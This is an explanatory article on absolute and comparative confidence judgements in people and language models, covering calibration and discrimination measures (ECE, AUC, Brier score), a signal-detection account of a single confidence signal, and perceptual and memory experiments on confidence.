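# Rating one answer and ranking several: absolute and comparative confidence in people and language models

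## Two ways of asking how sure someone is

A confidence judgement is a report of how likely one's own answer is to be right. Psychologists have collected these reports since the nineteenth century, mostly as ratings that people give after judging something they have seen or remembered. Researchers now also collect them from language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), because people act on the models' answers and want to be warned when they shouldn't.

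Suppose a person or a model is asked which English county Henry I was born in and what produces the colours in a soap bubble, and answers "Yorkshire" and "interference". The questioner could then ask, "How sure are you of Yorkshire?" The reply would be a number or a phrase, such as 70% or "fairly sure". The questioner could also ask, "Which of your two answers are you surer of?" The reply would then be a choice, perhaps the soap bubble. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) put both kinds of question to language models in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, and the two quiz items come from their test material.

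The 70% is an **absolute judgement**, a statement of confidence in one answer taken alone. Picking the soap bubble is a **comparative judgement**, a choice of which of one's own answers to two or more questions is most likely to be right.

Experimenters ask for both kinds of judgement in fairly ordinary language. For absolute judgements, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, told a model to answer a question and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. For comparative judgements, they showed the model two questions with the answers it had already given and asked, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" Steyvers and colleagues had the model choose before answering either question, so its choice was partly a prediction about answers it had not yet given.

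With people, the task often involves perception. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, participants looked for a target in two displays, decided for each whether the target was there, and then chose the decision they were more confident about. Psychologists call this design a confidence forced choice. The participants were right on 64% of the decisions they chose and 58% of the ones they passed over. The gap is modest, but the choices carried some information about which decisions were right.

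A choice between two answers doesn't show how confident a person is in either. Someone who picks the soap bubble may think both answers nearly certain or both hopeless. Two ratings, say 70% and 90%, show the confidence in each answer and which is higher, but ratings can tie. A respondent who gives "90%" to both answers may still lean one way when pressed to choose, which the ratings don't show.

### Three things that sound similar

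Comparing one's answers with each other differs from comparing oneself with other people. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) use the word overplacement for ranking oneself too high among others, as when a student guesses that her quiz score was the best in the class and half the class did better. They distinguish it from overestimation, as when a student believes he got five of ten questions right and got three. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors tend to reverse. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know little about their own performance and even less about everyone else's, so their guesses about others stay closer to what they expected beforehand.

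Researchers have also studied overplacement in language models. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answered questions and rated its confidence in the role of a randomly chosen person, an expert or a layman. This role-play concerns how a respondent stands relative to others, whereas a comparative judgement involves two answers from the same respondent.

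Choosing between candidate answers to a single question is also different from comparing confidence across questions. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write several solutions to one coding or mathematics problem and then grade them, either one at a time or in pairs. Picking the final solution by pairs improved accuracy by up to 10% over grading each alone. But solutions to the same problem can help a reader check each other. If two attempts at the same sum end in different numbers, at least one is wrong, and a reader can look for the step where they differ. Answers to unrelated questions, such as one about Henry I's birthplace and one about soap bubbles, don't help in this way, so the improvement doesn't show that models are better at comparative confidence.

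The remaining confusion comes from memory research, where "absolute" describes the evidence behind a judgement. In a forced-choice recognition test, a person sees two words and picks the one they studied earlier. Their confidence might depend on the balance of evidence between the two words, or only on the evidence for the word they picked. Zawadzka, Higham and Hanczakowski (2017) tested these two accounts in *Confidence in Forced-Choice Recognition*, and Hanczakowski, Butowska and colleagues (2020) reported four more experiments in *The dissociations of confidence from accuracy in forced-choice recognition judgments*. When they changed the strength of evidence for the wrong word, accuracy changed but confidence did not, which favours the second account. Under either account, the person's rating is an absolute judgement because it concerns a single decision.

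### Calibration and discrimination

Once a respondent has rated a batch of answers, there are two quite different things to check.

**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that level. If a respondent is well calibrated, 80% of the answers they rate at 80% are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that they were overconfident overall, with an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

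The usual summary is the **expected calibration error**, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often bins of width 0.1. In each bin the researcher takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, drops the sign, and then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

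Here *N* is the number of answers and *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number in bin *b*. Because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, it does not show whether a respondent is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus average accuracy.

**Discrimination** is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever numbers the respondent uses. The standard measure is **AUC**, also written AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUC is how often the bet wins. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. As a formula:

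$$\text{AUC} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{P}$$

*P* is the number of pairs made of one right and one wrong answer, *C* the number in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and *T* the number of ties. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explicitly gives half credit for ties. Some papers leave this out and write *C*/*P*, which gives the same number only when there are no ties, and language models often give different answers the same confidence.

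AUC stands for "area under the curve". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to draw the curve from confidence ratings by treating each level in turn as the cut-off for "high confidence" and plotting the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. They call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and over- or underconfidence "metacognitive bias", as does much of the psychological literature.

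*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that most published AUCs for language models on realistic factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones.

### Ten answers, two reporters

Confidence ratings can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at all, and they can distinguish them perfectly while being badly calibrated. For example, suppose two reporters rate the same ten answers, six right and four wrong. The first gives every answer 0.6. The second gives the right answers 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.95.

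| | Always 0.6 | 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, bins of width 0.1 | 0 | 0.374 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.361 |

The constant reporter puts all ten answers in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the gap between them is zero. But there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and all of them tie. Each tie gets half credit, so the AUC is 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point more generally: anyone who knows their overall accuracy can reach an ECE of zero by reporting it for every answer, without knowing which answers are wrong.

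The other reporter's ratings also all fall in one bin, from 0.9 to 1. They average 0.974 and accuracy is still 0.6, so the ECE is 0.374. (It would be 0.386 with bins fine enough to separate 0.95 from 0.99.) But the right answer has the higher rating in all 24 pairs, so AUC is 1. Fleming and Lau use a similar case, with 90% confidence in right answers and 80% in errors.

The badly calibrated reporter is much easier to fix than the constant one. Anyone who has seen enough of this reporter's record can read 0.99 as "right" and 0.95 as "wrong", which makes the calibration perfect. Relabelling can't help with the constant reporter, who gives the same number for right and wrong answers. Relabelling doesn't change AUC as long as it keeps the confidences in the same order. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest example, a model that inflates all its confidences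 by the same amount and keeps the same AUC.

The table's last row is a warning about single summary numbers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It mixes the two properties, and Fleming and Lau give the standard way to take it apart:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{outcome variance} + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution}$$

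Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, so it is related to discrimination. With six of ten answers right, the outcome variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both reporters. The constant reporter has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.24. The other reporter has the highest resolution possible here, 0.24, but a calibration error of 0.361, so its Brier score is 0.24 + 0.361 − 0.24 = 0.361. The constant reporter therefore gets the better Brier score, even though its confidence ratings can't be used to identify the four wrong answers.

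Milder versions occur in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence a model states in words, a consensus measure based on its behaviour, and a measure based on its internal activity. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to separate statistically, so ECE alone gave no basis for choosing among them. Yet the behavioural measure had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. The ECE comparison is rough because the figures come from somewhat different sets of questions for each measure.

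Shrivastava and colleagues use "AUC" for a different quantity, better called the selective accuracy area. It is the accuracy on the most confident share of answers, averaged over all shares. On the ten answers, the constant reporter would average 0.6, with ties broken at random, and the reporter with flawless discrimination would get about 0.89. Even a perfect ranking scores below 1 here, because the larger shares have to include wrong answers. These figures depend heavily on how many answers are right, and they are not directly comparable with ordinary AUCs.

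### Scores and kinds of question

Absolute and comparative judgements answer different kinds of question, while calibration and discrimination are ways of scoring the answers. This distinction is easy to lose because several fields also call the scores "absolute" and "relative". Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, call confidence "relative" when it ranks right answers above wrong ones and "absolute" when its values match true accuracy. Psychologists who study learning use relative and absolute accuracy in much the same sense. *Calibration Research* gives the example of a student who expects to get 85% of a test right and does, but feels sure of the items she got wrong and unsure of those she got right. Her absolute accuracy is perfect and her relative accuracy may be close to chance, but she has made no comparative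 judgement, because nobody asked her to compare one answer with another.

Researchers can score absolute judgements for both calibration and discrimination, but comparative judgements only for discrimination, because they contain no numbers to calibrate. Steyvers and colleagues score comparative judgements by taking pairs of questions in which the model got one right and the other wrong, and counting how often it chose the one it got right. This puts choices on the same scale as AUC. The AUC of a set of ratings equals the score a respondent would expect on such pairs if it chose the question it had rated higher and tossed a coin for ties. We can't tell from AUC computed from ratings whether people or models do anything like this when asked to compare.

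For the same reason, a gap between the two scores is weak evidence of two abilities. The reporter who says 0.99 and 0.95 has very poor calibration and perfect discrimination, yet both scores come from one set of ratings on one task. A badly labelled scale is enough to explain the gap. Stronger evidence would come from asking both kinds of question about the same answers, or from training on one kind and testing on the other. Either test should also account for difficulty because, as Fleming and Lau point out, AUC changes with how well the respondent does the underlying task, even if their self-knowledge stays the same.

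Such evidence would have to decide between two possibilities. A brain or a model may hold a confidence signal, an internal quantity that varies with the chance that an answer is right, and have two readouts for it. One turns the signal into a number, and the other compares two signals and picks the larger. Anything that makes the signal more accurate should then improve both judgements. Alternatively, giving a number and choosing between answers may be separately learned abilities. A model could then get much better at one and stay poor at the other, and someone who had checked its ratings would still have to check its choices. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions made on noisy evidence, turns the single-signal view into predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

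## What a single confidence signal would predict

Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, introduces it with the example of a foggy street where you hear something like footsteps, see a vague outline, and have to decide whether someone is coming. The theory assumes that your brain combines this evidence into one number. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so an empty street can sometimes produce a high number.

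To apply this to confidence, replace "someone is there" with "my answer is right". Each answer then produces a confidence signal *x*, which is higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones:

$$x \sim N(1,1)\ \text{if the answer is right},\qquad x \sim N(0,1)\ \text{if it is wrong}$$

*N*(1,1) is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The two curves overlap a good deal, so some wrong answers have stronger signals than some right ones.

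The model has two readouts. To rate an answer, the respondent compares *x* with one or more fixed cut-offs, called confidence criteria. With a single cut-off, the respondent says "sure" if *x* is above it and "unsure" if *x* is below it. To compare two answers, the respondent computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and picks the first answer if the result is positive.

Psychologists have proposed much more elaborate models than this. Shekhar and Rahnev (2023) compare 14 of them in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?* Most derive both the decision and the confidence from one stream of evidence, often with extra noise, and three posit separate pathways. In two of those three, confidence has its own noisy signal, correlated with the one behind the decision. But separate pathways for deciding and for feeling sure don't imply separate abilities for rating and comparing answers, because a person could use the same confidence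 signal to do both.

### Overconfidence cancels in a comparison

Suppose the respondent is right half the time. How likely is an answer to be right, given its signal? The odds are the height of the "right" curve at *x* divided by the height of the "wrong" curve. Landy works out the logarithm of this ratio for two such curves, and with means 1 apart it is simply *x* − ½. Turning the odds into a probability gives

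$$P(\text{right}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1/2)}}$$

An answer with a signal of 0.5 is therefore right 50% of the time, and one with a signal of 1.5 is right 73% of the time. A respondent who reports these probabilities is perfectly calibrated.

If the respondent adds 1 to every signal before reporting it, the effect is the same as lowering every cut-off by 1. This is a simple form of general overconfidence. The respondent now says 73% when the true figure is 50%, and 88% when it is 73%. Average stated confidence is about 69%, while accuracy is still 50%. Because every report is too high, the expected calibration error equals the difference between those averages, 0.19.

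In a comparison, the extra 1 drops out:

$$(x_1+1)-(x_2+1)=x_1-x_2$$

The respondent makes the same choices as before. AUC doesn't change either, since the order of the answers is the same. So a single signal can produce badly inflated ratings without making comparisons worse.

The shift cancels only if it applies to both answers. Suppose the respondent adds 1 to the signals for science answers and nothing to those for history answers. A wrong science answer then has the same distribution of signals as a right history answer, so the respondent picks the right one 50% of the time. The respondent picks a right science answer over a wrong history answer 92% of the time. The average over the two cases is 71%, compared with 76% when there is no shift.

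Mamassian and de Gardelle (2022), in *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm*, make the same point about a slightly different kind of overconfidence. In their model, overconfident people overestimate how precise their perception is, which multiplies the confidence signal rather than adding to it. When both decisions come from the same task, both signals are multiplied by the same factor, so the person's choices between them don't reveal the overconfidence. When the decisions come from different tasks, the choices can show that the person is more overconfident about one task than the other.

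### Why comparison and AUC agree

To find how often a comparison picks out the right answer, take one right answer with signal *x*<sub>R</sub> and one wrong answer with signal *x*<sub>W</sub>. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference between their means, 1 − 0 = 1, and its variance is the sum of their variances, 1 + 1 = 2. The respondent chooses correctly whenever this difference is above zero:

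$$P(x_R-x_W>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx 0.76$$

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

If ratings are fine enough to preserve every difference in the signal, their AUC is 0.76 too. Landy gives the proof. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of right answers above a cut-off *c* against the share of wrong ones, and that area is a stack of thin horizontal strips. The height of each strip is the share of right answers with signals at *c*, and its length, measured to the right-hand edge of the plot, is the share of wrong answers with signals below *c*. Adding up the strips gives

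$$\text{AUC}=\int P(x_W<c)\,f_R(c)\,dc=P(x_W<x_R)$$

where *f*<sub>R</sub> is the bell curve for right answers. The right-hand side is the chance that a right answer has a stronger signal than a wrong one, which is also how often a noiseless comparison succeeds.

The 0.76 figure assumes bell curves, which real confidence is unlikely to follow. Fleming and Lau point out that if the evidence behind a two-way decision is normally distributed, the confidence distributions for right and wrong decisions are not normal and differ in spread. The equality is more secure than the figure because, according to Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009) in *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*, the psychologist David Green's original proof holds for any plausible continuous distributions.

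Most tests of whether people's behaviour obeys the equality come from perception and memory experiments, in which people judge items one at a time or pick the target from a pair. Benjamin and colleagues describe the results as mixed. For example, Green and Moses reported two recognition experiments in 1966, and one fitted the prediction well while the other departed from it somewhat.

Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009), in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, start from the long-known finding that people do better when they pick the studied word from a pair than when they judge words singly. In the simple model, a respondent who labels single answers as right or wrong, with the best possible cut-off, succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 76% for pairs. The gain comes from having two signals, so it doesn't require any special skill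 at comparing. Jang and colleagues fitted several models to both test formats at once. The best model had a single memory-strength signal that varies more for studied words than for new ones. It fit best for 65% of participants in one data set and 40% in another, although in the second its predictions still differed detectably from what people did. This supports a single signal for recognising words, a task closely related to, but not the same as, comparing confidence in two of one's own answers.

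### What a coarse scale loses

Few respondents give ratings fine enough to preserve every difference in the signal. Suppose the respondent can say only "sure" or "unsure". Let *H* be the share of right answers rated "sure" and *F* the share of wrong answers rated "sure". The right answer gets the higher rating in a share *H*(1 − *F*) of right–wrong pairs. Ties count half, so

$$\text{AUC}=H(1-F)+\tfrac12\bigl[HF+(1-H)(1-F)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(H-F)$$

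A cut-off at 0.5, halfway between the two means, gives *H* = 0.69 and *F* = 0.31, so the AUC is 0.69. About 43% of the pairs tie.

The loss is much larger when the cut-off is badly placed. With the cut-off at −1, the respondent rates 98% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones as "sure". The AUC falls to 0.57 because 83% of the pairs tie. The signal is unchanged, so the same respondent would still pick the right answer in 76% of pairs if asked to compare. A language model that gives nearly every answer a confidence of 90% or more could likewise do better when asked to compare answers.

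Adding a few well-placed ratings recovers most of the loss. Four ratings with cut-offs at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 give an AUC of 0.74.

A finer scale preserves more information, but it may also add noise, because the respondent has to keep more cut-offs steady. Benjamin and colleagues argue that people have to remember their cut-offs and do so imperfectly. If all the cut-offs shift together by a random amount with standard deviation 1 from one rating to the next, the AUC of even a very fine rating falls from 0.76 to 0.69. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* also finds that such shifts make people look less sensitive than they are. In a recognition experiment that Benjamin and colleagues review, people appeared to distinguish studied from unstudied words best when they answered yes or no, less well on a four-point scale and worst on an eight-point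 scale.

### What comparing can lose

A comparison needs no cut-offs, but Mamassian and de Gardelle note that a person has to remember the first confidence until the second is available. They say it is unclear whether this is harder than keeping a set of cut-offs steady.

Suppose each reading in a comparison picks up independent noise with standard deviation 1. Each signal then has a variance of 2 and their difference has a variance of 4, so the respondent chooses correctly with probability

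$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt4}\right)=\Phi(0.5)\approx0.69$$

If only the first answer's signal picks up noise, because it has to wait in memory, the figure is Φ(1/√3) ≈ 0.72.

People may also favour one position. Landy reports that participants in forced-choice experiments often lean towards one of the two intervals. A respondent who adds 1 to whichever answer comes second would pick the right answer 50% of the time when it comes first and 92% when it comes second. The average is 71%, the same as when science answers received an extra 1 and history answers didn't.

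| How the respondent reads the signal | Right–wrong pairs ordered correctly, ties counting half |
|---|---|
| Very fine rating, steady cut-offs | 0.76 |
| Comparison, no noise | 0.76 |
| Four ratings, cut-offs at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.74 |
| Comparison, noise on the first answer only | 0.72 |
| Comparison, leaning towards one position by 1 | 0.71 |
| Comparison, noise on both answers | 0.69 |
| Very fine rating, wandering cut-offs | 0.69 |
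| Two ratings, cut-off at 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Two ratings, cut-off at −1 | 0.57 |

All of these figures come from the same signal. A single signal predicts that comparing will beat rating, sometimes by a wide margin, when the rating scale is coarse or lopsided and the comparison has fairly little noise. It predicts the reverse when the scale is good and the comparison is noisy. Mamassian and de Gardelle's full model can account for an even wider range of results, because it allows for both noise in the confidence signal and extra information that the original decision didn't use.

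Four findings would be better evidence for two abilities than a gap between the scores, although a single signal can produce some version of each: opposite orderings of the same answers, crossed dissociations, training gains that don't carry over, and interventions on internal states that change only one of the reports.

### Opposite orderings of the same answers

A person might rate "interference" above "Yorkshire" but, when asked to choose, be surer of "Yorkshire". This could not happen if both reports came from one signal without noise, but it is common with noise. If the signals for two right answers differ by chance, and every reading, whether for a rating or a choice, adds fresh noise with standard deviation 1, the ratings and the choice would disagree about a third of the time.

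A reversal therefore has to be reliable before it means much. Researchers can ask about the same answers many times, swap their order, and see whether the average ratings and the usual choices still disagree. To analyze the choices, they can use the law Louis Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which turns comparisons into distances along a scale. He meant it to cover the excellence of school work as well as physical quantities such as weight. In the simplest version, if a respondent picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time, A is twice as far above C as above B, and the respondent should pick A over C 92% of the time. Ratings based on the same signal should also put A first and C last.

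A single signal could produce even a reliable reversal if the respondent uses different cut-offs for different kinds of question. Benjamin and colleagues review evidence that people shift their cut-offs according to features of individual items, such as how common a word is. Suppose someone has a signal of 1.2 for a history answer and 1.0 for a science answer, but requires 1.5 before saying "sure" about history and only 0.8 about science. They will rate the science answer higher but choose the history answer when asked to pick between them. This explanation is much less plausible when the questions are of the same kind and similar difficulty, so reversals between such questions would be better evidence for two abilities.

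### Crossed dissociations

A single confidence signal can produce a crossed dissociation, in which one change improves only ratings and another improves only comparisons. Psychologists often take this pattern as a sign of two separate systems. In the simple model, ratings and comparisons are different readouts of the same *x*, and each change acts on only one readout. Moving the cut-off on a two-point scale from −1 to 0.5 raises the AUC from 0.57 to 0.69 without affecting comparisons. Removing the noise from both sides of a comparison raises its success rate from 0.69 to 0.76 without affecting ratings.

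The ranking of two people can reverse in the same way. In *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) invent two people, Tim and John, who each see 1,000 objects and later have to identify them in a set that also contains 1,000 new ones. Tim calls 900 of the old objects old, but also 500 of the new ones. John calls 800 of the old objects and 150 of the new ones old. Tim therefore classifies 70% of the objects correctly and John 82.5%. But when Brady and colleagues simulated a test in which each had to pick the old object from a pair, Tim scored 87.8% and John 78.9%. Tim had the better memory but called things old too readily. The numbers are hypothetical, though Brady and colleagues based them on real memory data.

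Evidence from patients with amnesia is similarly ambiguous. In one study they did relatively worse at judging single items than at choosing from pairs, which might suggest that the two tasks rely on different kinds of memory. Other studies did not find this difference. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the patients may have trouble keeping their cut-offs steady, and cite a later experiment in which patients had no special difficulty with single items early in the test but did on later trials. Cut-offs that drift during the test would explain this without a second memory system.

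One way to test an explanation of this kind is to average out the noise in the readouts. If noise with standard deviation 1 in each reading has reduced the AUC of fine ratings to 0.69, averaging ten independent ratings of each answer should bring it back to 0.75. Any difference that remains after averaging is less likely to come from unsteady ratings. A stronger test would be to change something that should affect the signal itself, such as how long people study the material. If the readouts stay fixed, a better signal should never raise one score and lower the other.

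### Training that does not carry over

Rating and comparing could rely on the same confidence signal even if training on one fails to help the other, as happened when Steyvers and colleagues trained language models. Training may improve only how the signal is turned into a rating or a choice, leaving the signal itself unchanged. For example, someone who learns to stop calling everything "sure" improves their ratings, but there is no reason to expect their comparisons to change.

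Practice at one task can improve the signal but barely change performance on the other. Suppose that practice at comparing raises the mean signal for right answers from 1 to 1.5. The accuracy of noiseless comparisons then rises from 0.76 to 0.86. If the respondent rates answers on a two-point scale with a cut-off at −1, the AUC of those ratings rises only from 0.57 to 0.58. An experimenter could easily report that the training had not transferred, even though the signal behind the ratings had improved a great deal.

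A failure of transfer would be convincing only if training improved discrimination in the trained judgement, since better calibration could come from relabelling alone. The untrained judgement would also need room to improve and a readout good enough to show any improvement. It would help to know how much practice the untrained judgement then needs to reach the same level. If a few examples of how to use the rating scale are enough, the signal was probably already there.

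### Interventions on internal states

The most direct test would be to change the internal state of a brain or a language model and see which reports change with it. But in the simple model, an intervention that adds 1 to the signal of every answer raises every rating without changing any comparison. An experimenter who saw that only the ratings changed might wrongly conclude that the altered state is used for rating but not for comparing, when both readouts use it.

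The better experiment changes the signal for only one of the two answers. If the intervention adds 1 to the signal of a wrong answer, that answer should get the ratings of a typical right one. It should also be chosen more often in comparisons, so the respondent's accuracy on such pairs should fall from 76% to 50%. If a single signal underlies both ratings and comparisons, both effects should occur and their sizes should be linked.

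If an intervention raises the rating but doesn't change the choice, someone who believes in a single signal can still reply that the intervention missed the signal and altered the later step that turns it into a number. Answering this requires an independent reason to think that the altered state is the signal. One approach comes from work on monkeys by William Newsome and colleagues, which Landy describes. They recorded single neurons while monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. When the dots moved at random, the researchers calculated how well a neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice, using the same area measure as AUC. The equivalent here would be to look for internal activity that predicts both a respondent's ratings and its choices, and then alter that activity for one answer at a time. If only the ratings changed, the choices would have to depend on something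 else.

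## How people rate their confidence in one answer

In the one-signal model, a respondent rates an answer by comparing the answer's signal with a few fixed cut-offs. The model doesn't specify what goes into the signal, how people choose the cut-offs or how consistently they apply them. Psychologists have studied these questions mostly with short perceptual tasks, because one person can complete thousands of trials and the experimenter can control how hard each one is.

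In one of the three data sets that Shekhar and Rahnev used to compare models, 20 people saw a faint striped patch, tilted 45° left or right, for a tenth of a second. With one click they reported the direction and their confidence, from 50% to 100%. The scale started at 50% because someone who guesses between two directions is right half the time.

The simplest account of that click starts with a single number for the evidence, negative if the patch looked tilted to the left and positive if it looked tilted to the right. The person chooses an answer by the number's sign and is more confident the farther it is from zero. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 1 for right tilts and −1 for left tilts, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The person then answers 84% of trials correctly. If they say "sure" whenever the evidence is more than 1.5 from zero, they say it on 31% of trials and are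 correct on 98% of those, compared with 78% of the rest.

Other accounts change what goes into the confidence signal. Some add evidence that arrives after the decision. In others, people consider only the evidence for the answer they chose, so someone who answers "right" ignores how much the patch looked tilted to the left. People may also factor in how visible the patch was overall, which doesn't indicate which way it tilted.

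A four-point scale needs six cut-offs, three for each answer, and people may not hold them steady. Shekhar and Rahnev think unsteady cut-offs are a more likely source of extra noise in ratings than a noisy signal. But if the noise follows a bell curve, the two explanations predict the same ratings. Their predictions differ only for comparisons, which a noisy signal would make worse but unsteady cut-offs would not.

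### How well the models fit

Shekhar and Rahnev fitted their models to each person's answers and ratings, and scored the fit with the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L$$

*L* is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, so the score penalizes flexibility. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table gives the runner-up's deficit, summed over all participants.

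| Task | People and trials each | Best model | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Xs or more Os in a grid, one difficulty level | 59 people, 3,350 trials | Noisy cut-offs, noisiest for high ratings | Noisy estimate of one's own reliability, 125 points worse |
| Tilt of a striped patch, three difficulty levels | 20 people, 2,800 trials | Noisy cut-offs, noisiest for high ratings | Separate but correlated evidence for confidence, 74 points worse |
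| Direction of moving dots, eight difficulty levels | 45 people, 1,600 trials | Evidence for the chosen answer only | Evidence mixed with visibility, 268 points worse |

The model that fit best on the moving dots had been among the three worst on the other two tasks, probably because people's confidence in their errors followed a different pattern. On the tilt task, easier patches made people more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. A model with a single quantity of evidence predicts this, because when the evidence for the correct tilt is strong, noise can barely push it past zero, so errors fall close to the boundary, where confidence is low. On the moving dots, people grew more confident in both their correct answers and their errors as the task got easier. That pattern fits someone who considers only the evidence for the chosen answer, because the evidence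 for a wrong answer has to be unusually strong to beat strong evidence for the correct one.

Neither winning model therefore works in general. Shekhar and Rahnev then combined the noisy cut-offs with the impression of visibility. The combined model beat the previous winner by 215 points on the moving dots and wasn't reliably different from the best model on the tilt task. This is promising, but they designed the model after seeing where the others had failed on the same data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

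The average fit also leaves out differences between people. Adding the winning model's type of noise to the cut-offs significantly improved the fit for 34 of the 59 people in the first task, 11 of 20 in the second and 22 of 45 in the third. The basic model, with perfectly steady cut-offs, was good enough for the others.

The comparison is less informative about whether confidence has its own stream of evidence. A model with separate evidence for confidence came second on the tilt task, but when Shekhar and Rahnev simulated data from that model and ran their fitting procedure on the data, the procedure usually selected a different model.

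### Confidence and the chance of being right

One hypothesis is that people report their estimate of the chance that their answer is correct. A task with only one difficulty level can't test this, because more evidence always means a higher chance of being correct, so a cut-off on one is equivalent to a cut-off on the other. When difficulty varies, the same amount of evidence can imply different chances of being correct. With a standard deviation of 1, evidence of 1 in favour of a right tilt means a 73% chance of being correct if the patches produce mean evidence of ±0.5, but a 95% chance if they produce ±1.5.

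The model that uses the chance of being right fitted worst of the 14 in both tasks with several difficulty levels. This isn't decisive, because the model also fitted people's accuracy badly, which may account for much of its poor score.

Better evidence comes from studies in which people were more confident in one condition than in another but no more accurate. Rahnev's 2026 review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, covers a literature of well over 50 such studies from the previous 15 years. Noise in the ratings can't usually explain the difference in confidence, because it averages out over many trials.

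The most common method is to make everything in the display stronger. For example, experimenters overlay left-tilted and right-tilted stripes and ask which set has the higher contrast. When they raise the contrast of both sets so that accuracy stays the same, people still become more confident. Most studies of this type have found the same effect, though a few have found the reverse, including some in which people judged the average colour of a group of patches.

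Rahnev argues against the explanation that people look only at the evidence for the answer they chose. It predicts more confidence in some hard choices than in easy ones, but people are less confident in the hard ones. In Rahnev's simulation, the task is to pick the circle with more dots, and the circles contain either 100 and 80 dots or 100 and 99. Accuracy is 83% for the first pair and 52% for the second. If confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen circle, the simulated person is highly confident on 27% of the easy trials and 43% of the hard ones, because whichever circle is chosen on a hard trial tends to look very full.

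Rahnev prefers an explanation called variance neglect, which he and his colleagues first proposed in 2011. It holds that people don't allow for extra noise in the evidence when they rate their confidence. Suppose a stronger display doubles both the average evidence and its noise. In the earlier example, the means become ±2 and the standard deviation becomes 2, so accuracy is still 84%. But if the person keeps their cut-offs at 1.5 from zero, they say "sure" on 64% of trials, up from 31%. Later experiments suggest that people do allow for the extra noise, but not enough.

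This is difficult to check directly, because nobody can observe a person's internal evidence. Rahnev describes a later study in which he and Shekhar gave three such tasks to artificial neural networks, whose internal evidence they could measure. Like people, the networks became more confident without becoming more accurate, and the stronger displays had made their internal evidence more variable. This makes variance neglect more plausible in people, although people may not work in the same way as the networks.

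These cases are exceptions, since in most experiments anything that makes people more accurate also makes them more confident. So people's ratings carry information about their chance of being right, but we shouldn't treat the signal behind the ratings as that chance.

### What happens to the rejected options

Hanczakowski and colleagues found that when people rate their confidence in an answer on a two-option memory test, they largely ignore how good the other option was. In their first experiment, 40 students studied pairs of unrelated words, such as "dog–spoon" and "tree–hospital". In one test they had to tell an original pair from a rearranged one, such as "tree–watch". In the other they had to tell a rearranged pair from two new words. They got 72% right on the first test and 81% on the second, but their average confidence in their right answers was higher on the first, at 78% compared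 with 75%.

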